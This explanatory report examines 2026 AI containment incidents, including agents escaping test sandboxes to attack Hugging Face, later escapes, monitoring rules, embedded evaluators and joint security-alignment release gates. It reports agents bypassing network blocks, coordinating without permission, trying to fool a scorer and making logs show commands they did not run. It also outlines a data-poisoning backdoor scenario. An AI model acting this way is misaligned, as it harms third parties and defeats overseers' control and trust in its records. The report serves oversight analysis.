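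The two chapters describe parts of the same process. In early May, for example, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. Its environment blocked the internet, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. When training then rewards agents that get around such obstacles, a security control helps create the conditions in which the model learns to look for gaps in security controls. Security staff can block the network and researchers can write sound tasks without either group noticing the combined effect. To notice it, they would have to check, whenever the network rules change, which training tasks can no longer be done properly.

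OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. That should reduce escape attempts, while better isolation should make each attempt less likely to succeed. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that stronger security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its commercial safeguards would have helped. In some preliminary tests, the standing instructions and software it uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for customers but helps less in research, where developers sometimes have to remove those safeguards. Containment therefore needs to be strongest for the models with the fewest behavioural restraints.

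### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agent runs, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks were important and that agents coordinated without permission, but they give a more precise account of the motive.

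OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task. They believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answer legitimately, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's summary also says that many agents continued after they had the answer. It adds that OpenAI's version of the test did not include a check for legitimacy, so the attack did not raise their scores.

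How a developer prevents this depends on the agents' goal. The developer has to hide the answers if the agents are trying to get them, and also has to protect the grading software and the logs if the agents are trying to deceive the scorer.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the agents managed to alter the logs. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their collection, in which agents ran one command but made it appear that they had run another. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received, but OpenAI has not explained this. The false entries found were small, obvious tests, though Wijk and colleagues warn that they could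 have missed subtler ones.

Both accounts found that agents rarely tried to deceive people and were mostly concerned with the automated scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because a false log misleads human readers even if the agent did not intend it to.

The outside investigation has other limits. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the investigators could not run the main model. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and some of that analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that they considered how their drafting might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*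 argued against calling it independent, because OpenAI had control over the text.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, which is its most important limit for the organisational questions. Wijk and colleagues can confirm much of what the agents did, but not who knew about the signals in May and June or why the tests resumed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

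### Pauses, monitoring and the 30-minute rule

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the paused workloads one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in August.

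The biggest change was in monitoring. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but they had not been running on the ExploitGym evaluations. The company had concentrated them on work it considered riskier, such as internal coding, where models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It probably assumed that the sandbox made the hacking tests safer. If so, the decision about behavioural monitoring depended on a security boundary that had already failed in May. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described paying close attention to agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring".

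OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. It says it will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

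The new procedure has two 30-minute targets. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default in cases of uncertainty. But it applies only if someone classes the alert as serious enough, which the June responders may not have done. OpenAI is therefore writing common criteria for both security signals and model behaviour, and specifying which teams must take part, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

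Agents can also do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38, and within 26 minutes they had shared working credentials with one another. The attack lasted days, so a halt within an hour would still have prevented most of it.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate comes from running the monitors on past records, after engineers had used knowledge of this incident to improve the monitors. The result is good evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that they would catch an attack that looks different.

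### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent training on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. In July, OpenAI had taken more than a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

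OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Monitoring limited the consequences of a security failure, as independent layers are meant to do. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed, so the response may not have worked perfectly.

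OpenAI stopped the affected run and then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It later said the whole pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after July had proved insufficient.

OpenAI did not restart the affected run, even after closing the gap. The agent had attempted to escape although the reward system already penalised this kind of escape, so OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment measures. This September response treated the escape as evidence about the model as well as the network, whereas in July the company had repaired a service and resumed testing the same model.

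On 25 September, OpenAI also disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case the agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agencies involved said they had found no sign of harm or of access to non-public information.

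When training resumed, OpenAI barred its frontier models from live internet access, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. It also used its strongest models to attack the new environment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these agents found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

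### Anthropic's test-environment incidents

Anthropic had similar problems, although outside partners ran the tests. In July and August, it reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three incidents, according to 北京商报. Partners had misconfigured the network isolation, and models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 reached real servers outside the test. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the Python repository. Two affected companies did not know about the incidents until Anthropic told them.

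Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only what a retrospective search found. The rate is also a weak basis for comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, because most of the runs presumably had working isolation and gave the model no easy way to escape.

In these cases the boundary between security and alignment also fell between organisations, because Anthropic knew its models while the partners controlled the networks. A partner could treat an escape as a configuration error and Anthropic could treat it as misbehaviour, and both would be partly right.

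Unclear instructions can contribute to unsanctioned actions. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model took two such actions on the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute listed as a possible cause that nobody had told the agents how they could use their internet access. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the exact prompt used in the July attack. Unclear instructions are unlikely to explain that attack fully, because many agents wrote that it was outside their task and joined anyway.

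Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. In August, the company had said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported.

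## When secrecy and oversight conflict

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their security and promised outside evaluators a closer look at their models. These efforts can conflict, because a developer keeps weights, training data and internal findings secret by letting fewer people see them, but the people who check a model's behaviour often need access to all three.

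### A researcher who needs the weights

Suppose an interpretability researcher, who studies models' internal calculations, wants to find out whether the coding assistant can tell when evaluators are testing it. The researcher runs the assistant on thousands of prompts, records its internal activity and looks for a pattern that appears during tests but not during ordinary work. The researcher then suppresses that pattern while the assistant is running and checks whether its code gets worse. The researcher can't do this through a chat window, because it requires reading and changing numbers in the middle of the model's calculations.

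Suppose the developer follows the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability inside the weight enclaves, where only tested, signed programs may run. The researcher needs the highest of five levels of vetting to enter any area with equipment from the secure network unescorted, and a second person has to be present. On an ordinary computer, the researcher might try 40 small variations in a day, one after another, because each result suggests the next variation. If signing each variation takes a day, the same work takes eight weeks.

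Taking the data out of the building doesn't solve the problem, because too little of it can leave. If the assistant has 100 layers and each layer represents a token with 10,000 two-byte numbers, the internal activity comes to two megabytes per token. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, 50 gigabytes can leave the secure network each month. The activity for 25,000 tokens, or fewer than 20,000 words, would use up that whole allowance.

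The recordings are also sensitive. Much of a model consists of matrices, grids of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. Anyone who has about 10,000 independent inputs to a matrix of this width, and the matching outputs, can calculate its weights by solving linear equations. A security officer therefore has a good reason to refuse to release the recordings.

### Does strong security slow safety research?

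Some safety researchers argue that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow their work, perhaps more than it would slow research on making models more capable. Several of the methods they consider most promising in the short term, such as monitoring models and testing ways to contain them, need many people to run many experiments on the strongest model available. Under strict security, researchers wait for approvals, lose convenient software and hear less about other teams' results. They may also be unable to use the newest model as an assistant, which will hinder them more as models get better at research.

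This is plausible, but it rests on experience and judgement rather than a measured comparison. It is also a weak argument for lax security, because a safety team has no control over a stolen model. An intruder who can corrupt the monitoring system could undo the team's work without stealing anything.

Developers can reduce how much secrecy hinders oversight in several ways. One is a controlled interface, which lets researchers run approved operations, such as measuring or suppressing a known pattern in the model's activity, without direct access to the weights. The interface returns only small results. This suits established methods, such as those in OpenAI's new monitors, which pass on only suspicious cases. It is less useful for inventing methods, because the interface's designers have to anticipate what researchers will want to measure. Someone also has to check that the interface reports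 the model's activity accurately.

Researchers can instead work inside the secure facility, which is less convenient but preserves their full access. The SL5 draft allows offices in other cities to join the secure network over encrypted links if they meet the same physical requirements, which might let researchers submit signed programs without travelling to the data centre. They can also develop their code on an open model such as Olmo 3 and bring only the last few versions inside. If the researcher in the example tried 35 of the 40 variations outside, the wait for signatures would fall from eight weeks to one. But this works only if the open model shows the behaviour being studied, and a weaker model may not recognise tests.

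When access is scarce, a developer can also give safety work priority. RAND allows 50 people to work directly on the weights at SL3, and a company could reserve some of those places, along with part of the code-signing queue, for people who check the model's behaviour. Otherwise, teams with product deadlines will probably get most of this access. Deciding what counts as safety work is difficult, since a study of how a model reasons could make it both safer and more capable.

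Training data may be more useful to auditors than weights, since it has helped more in auditing experiments. A developer that builds an elaborate facility for studying the weights but hides the training data might be withholding the better evidence.

### Fewer people who know, fewer who notice

Compartmentalisation, which RAND's study of algorithmic insights recommends, keeps a spy in one team from learning much about the others, but it also makes colleagues less likely to notice tampering. An employee who finds a strange document in a dataset may not know which model will train on it, and the engineer who sees that model misbehave may not be allowed to search the dataset.

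A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each engineer with access has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile and a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular act of tampering. Two reviewers, whose job is to look for tampering, each have the same 1 per cent chance of being hostile but a 60 per cent chance of noticing the act.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is hostile | Chance that at least one notices |
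|---|---|---|
| 40 engineers | 33% | 87% |
| 5 engineers | 5% | 23% |
| 5 engineers and 2 reviewers | 7% | 88% |

The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that people notice things independently, though colleagues often share blind spots. But it suggests that a small group can detect as much as a large one if some of its members have the job of looking. These reviewers need to see the data, the code and the test results together, so they would be valuable recruits for a spy. A developer can limit the damage by giving them read-only access to all three.

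Banerjee and Aarne recommend both insider-threat programmes and audits of data and models, and rightly describe them as complementary. But every auditor is another insider with access to secrets. OpenAI ran into this problem in autumn 2026.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

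OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, which it did not specify.

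*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The inquiry reportedly began after a September news article about Astra, a model whose design was said to make its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the team found that the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt.

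*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, gives the researchers' account. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the article, which they say undermined their own work. They believe all their outside contacts were part of their jobs, and say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

Each also responds to a more specific complaint. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, consulted his managers and coordinated with board members and senior executives. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting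 and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe norms that changed without warning. Both could be right about different rules, since a policy might clearly forbid sharing model designs and still leave staff unsure what they could tell an evaluator the company had invited.

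Greenblatt was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had cited that investigation to Congress. Congressman Greg Casar noted in a follow-up letter that the company's response to his questions had pointed to assessments by METR and Redwood Research. At least some contact between OpenAI's staff and Greenblatt was therefore legitimate. This doesn't establish what the disputed messages contained or whether they concerned the investigation.

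Insider-risk programmes look for warning signs such as frequent contact with outsiders, private messaging and access to documents beyond a person's role. An employee who works with outside evaluators will show the first sign simply by doing the job. To tell that employee from a spy, the security team needs a written record of whom the employee may speak to, about what and through which channel. Without one, the team has to judge intent from circumstances. Disappearing messages make this harder because they leave neither the company nor the employee with evidence of whether a secret was leaked.

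If Wang's account is accurate, the company failed to control access properly. Employees who see a colleague dismissed after reporting such a mistake may keep quiet about their own, and the security team would learn of fewer problems.

At the end of October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives were still asking OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The answers aren't in the public record, nor is whether a manager had approved the contacts or whether OpenAI treats staff who leak for other reasons the same way. The recording device found in a conference room around 30 September probably didn't prompt the inquiry, since the phone checks reportedly followed the Astra article.

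### Letting outsiders in

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside a company. Outsiders have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model may already have done damage in internal use, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on things that testing a checkpoint cannot show, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to alerts. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. The Hugging Face attack supports the argument because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

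Pressure for access grew in September, when Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the summer's failures. Three days later, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

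OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets terms for a secure on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

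| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed scope | Agreed scope, on site |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Main subject | Broad | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
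| Company's control over reports | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | Redactions and requests for delay |

Apollo Research's assignment covers training, evaluations and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its staff will also examine whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which will help readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or was unable to look. Transluce's assignment, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is narrower, but it addresses a weakness in any safety report by assessing the quality of the tests behind the results.

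NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

A fixed scope protects secrets and gives assessors a question they can answer in a few weeks. But the warnings before the Hugging Face attack were spread across several teams, and an assessor allowed to study only alignment tests might never have seen the security alerts. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to follow a problem from one team to another. They are also six more people who could leak Anthropic's secrets or have their accounts stolen, so they need the same vetting and logging as employees with similar access.

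### What redaction costs the reader

An assessor can see everything and still be unable to show readers why a conclusion is sound. METR has tried to limit this problem by disclosing what it leaves out. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

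METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report containing five passages left out of the public one. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its view, so that readers could see which conclusions depended on evidence they could not check.

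Readers have to take much more on trust in METR's 5 November report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

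Readers therefore cannot judge for themselves how much of the speed-up might come from more computing power instead of AI assistance, or whether another analyst would have reached a different figure from the same data. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and readers cannot tell which of the two is right. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on how fast its progress is accelerating.

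Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND treats this kind of knowledge as worth protecting, and publishing it could speed up the race that safety researchers worry about. But the case shows that a right to narrow redactions can have broad effects if the strongest evidence is a few figures and charts. The public still gains from METR's access, since an outsider has seen the evidence and is free to contradict the company. But the public gets a trusted opinion that it cannot reproduce. A second assessor with access to the same material could test that opinion without revealing the evidence to competitors.

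### What protected reporting channels would need

Embedded assessors can't observe everything, so developers also depend on employees to report what they see. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, called for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for protection for people who go public after other routes fail. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

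Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI two months earlier illustrates the danger of leaving this to the company. By his account, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about poor security and sent it to the board after a serious incident, and OpenAI reprimanded him for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him, giving a leak as its reason, which he disputes. He says the company told him it would not have dismissed him without the memo. His warning was about security, so staff who worry about theft may need protection as much as those who worry about alignment.

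California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

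An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list of recipients. The provision also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices an unexplained checkpoint might not qualify. The engineer may also be unable to show that the checkpoint poses a catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it. A useful channel would accept reports of suspected tampering from anyone with access, including contractors, without requiring proof of danger.

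The people who receive an employee's report need permission to see the secrets it involves. If they can inspect the logs, data or model inside the company, the employee doesn't have to copy anything or describe a confidential design on a personal phone. Embedded assessors could receive these reports if their agreements allowed it. The reporting channel should keep a permanent record that neither the employee's manager nor the executives can alter, since either might be the subject of the report.

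Whoever receives a warning also has to act on it. Constantin cites an account by House Democrats, based on New York Times reporting, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. In that account, executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The warning reached people with the power to fix the problem, but no independent body had to review their answer. A deadline for a written response, with an appeal to a board committee that can pause the work, would have made the warning harder to dismiss.

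Security staff still need to investigate leaks, including leaks by people who have raised concerns. If they suspect an employee who recently made a report, someone outside the security team's chain of command could review the evidence and hear the employee's response before any dismissal. The company could suspend the employee's access to the weights during the review, and could still remove a real spy.

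Confidentiality agreements need an exception for reporting tampering to an approved recipient. The vetting scheme in the SL5 draft imposes stricter obligations on people with more sensitive access, including restrictions after they leave. These employees are the most likely to see tampering, and they would need to know in advance that reporting it this way does not break their agreement.

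## What combined controls would look like

A protected reporting channel helps only after someone has noticed tampering. A developer can make tampering more likely to be noticed by having security staff and the people who check behaviour approve each stage of a release together, using the same records. Most of the checks already exist in some form. The developer would add a rule that no stage begins until both groups have accepted the evidence from the previous stage.

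### One release, seven gates

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant buys 40,000 worked examples of bug fixes and fine-tunes the assistant on them. The table covers the steps from the delivery of the data to an alert after the new version's release. "Documented" means published accounts describe a developer taking the step, and "proposed" covers recommendations and draft standards. Every pair of owners is a proposal. Companies publish little about their internal procedures, so some proposed steps may already be routine somewhere.

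| Gate | Evidence | Two owners | What stops the process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the data | Supplier's records, hash of the delivery, screening results | Data researcher; security engineer | A hash mismatch, or a suspicious example that nobody can explain | Proposed |
| Approve the training change | Purpose, code, list of data, reward settings | Researcher who did not propose it; security engineer | No stated purpose, or data that nobody has admitted | Documented for code, otherwise proposed |
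| Sign the checkpoint | Provenance record, hash of the finished file | Training lead; keeper of the signing key | A gap in the record | Signing tools exist; routine use proposed |
| Bind the test results to the hash | Scores, logs, versions of the harness and grader | Evaluation researcher; keeper of the logs | A failed test, or a run that started but left no result | Proposed |
| Approve the release | All the records so far, with known weaknesses | Safety lead; security lead | A refusal by either owner | Staged reviews documented; joint veto proposed |
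| Verify the served model | Hashes of the weights, adapters and fixed prompt on each server | Serving engineer; evaluation researcher | Any combination of files without test results | Documented in one open project, otherwise proposed |
| Respond to an alert | The alert, records of the model's actions, a list of where it runs | On-call security engineer; on-call alignment researcher | No proof within a set time that the alert is false | Documented |

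When the data arrives, the two owners look for different faults. The security engineer confirms that the delivery matches the supplier's hash and that nobody has edited it since. The researcher looks for examples that would teach the assistant to write insecure code, which a hash cannot reveal. The closest published precedent is the staging area for outside data in the draft SL5 standard. Signatories of the EU Code must check training data for tampering or take an equivalent measure.

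OpenAI requires several people to approve access to sensitive resources and the merging of code into its deployment branch, according to *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, Swipe Insight's summary of the company's own account. Rules for code don't necessarily cover changes to the data mix or the reward, either of which can alter a model's behaviour. A new reward based on users' ratings helped produce the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and a reviewer who read only the code might have seen nothing wrong. Whoever approves such a change therefore needs to know which answers the training will reward.

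Once the company signs the finished file, every later check uses its hash as the reference. Keeping the test results with the signed record, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, would make it hard to attach an older model's results to a newer one. It would also show when engineers had compressed the assistant to make it cheaper to run but nobody had tested the compressed version.

An evaluation researcher helps verify the served model because evaluators know which combination of weights, adapters and prompt their results cover. Machines in the INTELLECT-2 project already compare hashes before they load a checkpoint. A commercial developer would also compare the files on the server with the list of combinations that passed the tests.

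The gates depend on one another. If nobody screens the data, the company may sign a poisoned model. If nobody ties the test results to a hash, the servers may load the approved file even though the evaluators tested a different one. If nobody checks the servers, customers may be using a different file from the one the evidence covers.

These links also help after an alert. Suppose a customer reports that the assistant has started leaving passwords in the code it writes. Responders read the hash of the served file, look up the training change behind it and find the 40,000 purchased examples. They can then stop every other model that was trained on the same delivery. Without those records, they would have to investigate the prompt, the weights and the tests separately while deciding whether to take the assistant offline.

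### Four conditions, and the chance that one fails

A claim that the released assistant behaves acceptably, based on its tests and training records, needs four conditions to hold:

- The served model is the tested one.
- The training inputs are as recorded.
- The tests measured what they claim to measure.
- The results carry over to real use.

Security controls do most of the work for the first two conditions, and behavioural assurance does most of it for the others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the conditions fail in 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of releases, in the order listed. The chance that at least one fails can't be larger than the sum:

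P(at least one fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.18

The sum is an upper limit because it double-counts any release in which two conditions fail. The true figure is at least 10 per cent, the chance that the results don't carry over. If the failures were independent, it would be about 17 per cent.

If the security team improved its server checks tenfold, so that the wrong model was in use in only 0.1 per cent of releases, the upper limit would fall only from 18 to 17.1 per cent. Halving the chance that test results fail to carry over would instead lower the limit to 13 per cent.

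The server check is still worthwhile because the company could achieve it with ordinary engineering, whereas nobody has a reliable way to halve the last figure or even to measure it. But the calculation shows why excellent weight security adds so little to a claim about behaviour when the behavioural evidence is weak. Likewise, better tests would barely help if there were a 30 per cent chance that someone had replaced the tested model.

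If a condition fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the assistant may still behave well. The 18 per cent is therefore not the chance of harm. To work that out, a developer would need a separate estimate of how often a release goes wrong when the argument for it has failed.

### Why one insider can cause several failures

The 18 per cent limit holds regardless of how the failures are related. But developers also rely on their controls as layers, expecting any backdoor that gets past the data screening to face a later test or reviewer. How well this works depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently.

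With the same figures, all four conditions would fail together in one release in a million if the failures were independent. Suppose instead that 0.5 per cent of releases involve a hostile insider who can edit the data records, the test settings and the list of files that the servers accept. The insider can break the first three conditions directly, and can break the fourth, that test results carry over to real use, by choosing a cue that appears only in customers' code. All four conditions then fail together in at least one release in 200, or 5,000 times as often. The individual failure rates need not change, so a company that tracked only those rates would not notice the difference.

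An outsider with stolen passwords can do the same. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in late 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several pre-training engineers. They use them to learn how the company filters its data, then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will accept. The resulting coding agent adds subtle bugs only when the code looks American. The attackers could also require a second cue, such as a particular company's name, that is unlikely to appear in the developer's own tests. In this scenario, the attackers use one theft of credentials to get past both the data screening and the evaluations, and researchers at the company take about nine months to discover the problem. By then, nobody can separate safe code from compromised code, and government and industry have to rewrite much of their software.

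Several precautions would make failures less likely to occur together. The company can make sure no single account has write access at two neighbouring gates. Evaluators can write some of their tests after the checkpoint is signed, so nobody involved in training knows what to avoid. The two owners of a gate can report to different managers.

AI systems that do staff work need similar treatment. A developer that uses the same model to screen data, grade tests and sort alerts gives that model influence over most of the process. A flaw in the model, or a loyalty that someone has planted in it, could affect every check at once. Using a model from a different training process for at least one of these jobs would reduce this risk.

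Banerjee and Aarne group the available defences into securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model and controlling the model in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped. Runtime monitoring can catch some failures that earlier checks missed, but it can overlook behaviour nobody anticipated, and it achieves little unless someone acts on what it finds.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

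OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it combines these defences. On 18 November 2026, it published a document describing the protections it relies on as a model moves from research to staff use and then public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says a model must pass a safety review before each move, and that the review assesses both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

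The balance between protections changes between research and public use. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation. It says strictness is also needed at this stage because research can involve much larger groups of agents than public use. About 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, for example.

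OpenAI describes the move to internal use as a large change in risk. Staff start using the model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Isolation no longer provides much protection, so the company has to rely more on the model's alignment. Before this move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety and security restrictions. It also replays records of past coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave in ordinary work.

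Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and has outsiders test its most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from the internal stage for signs that the model's underlying behaviour has changed. This review is a good example of a shared gate because it uses records from a security control as evidence about behaviour.

By November, OpenAI had also introduced safety cases. Its September guidelines for them cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of failures in similar parts, but a frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

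Even an imperfect safety case can be useful if it states its assumptions. An agent's escape onto the live internet in September plainly contradicted an assumption in OpenAI's safety case for that training, whereas in July there was no such document to compare events with. A safety case can fail less visibly if it omits an assumption because each team thinks another has checked it. The four conditions above would make a reasonable minimum list of assumptions, each with a named owner.

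### A central way to stop a model

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can stop any of those jobs.

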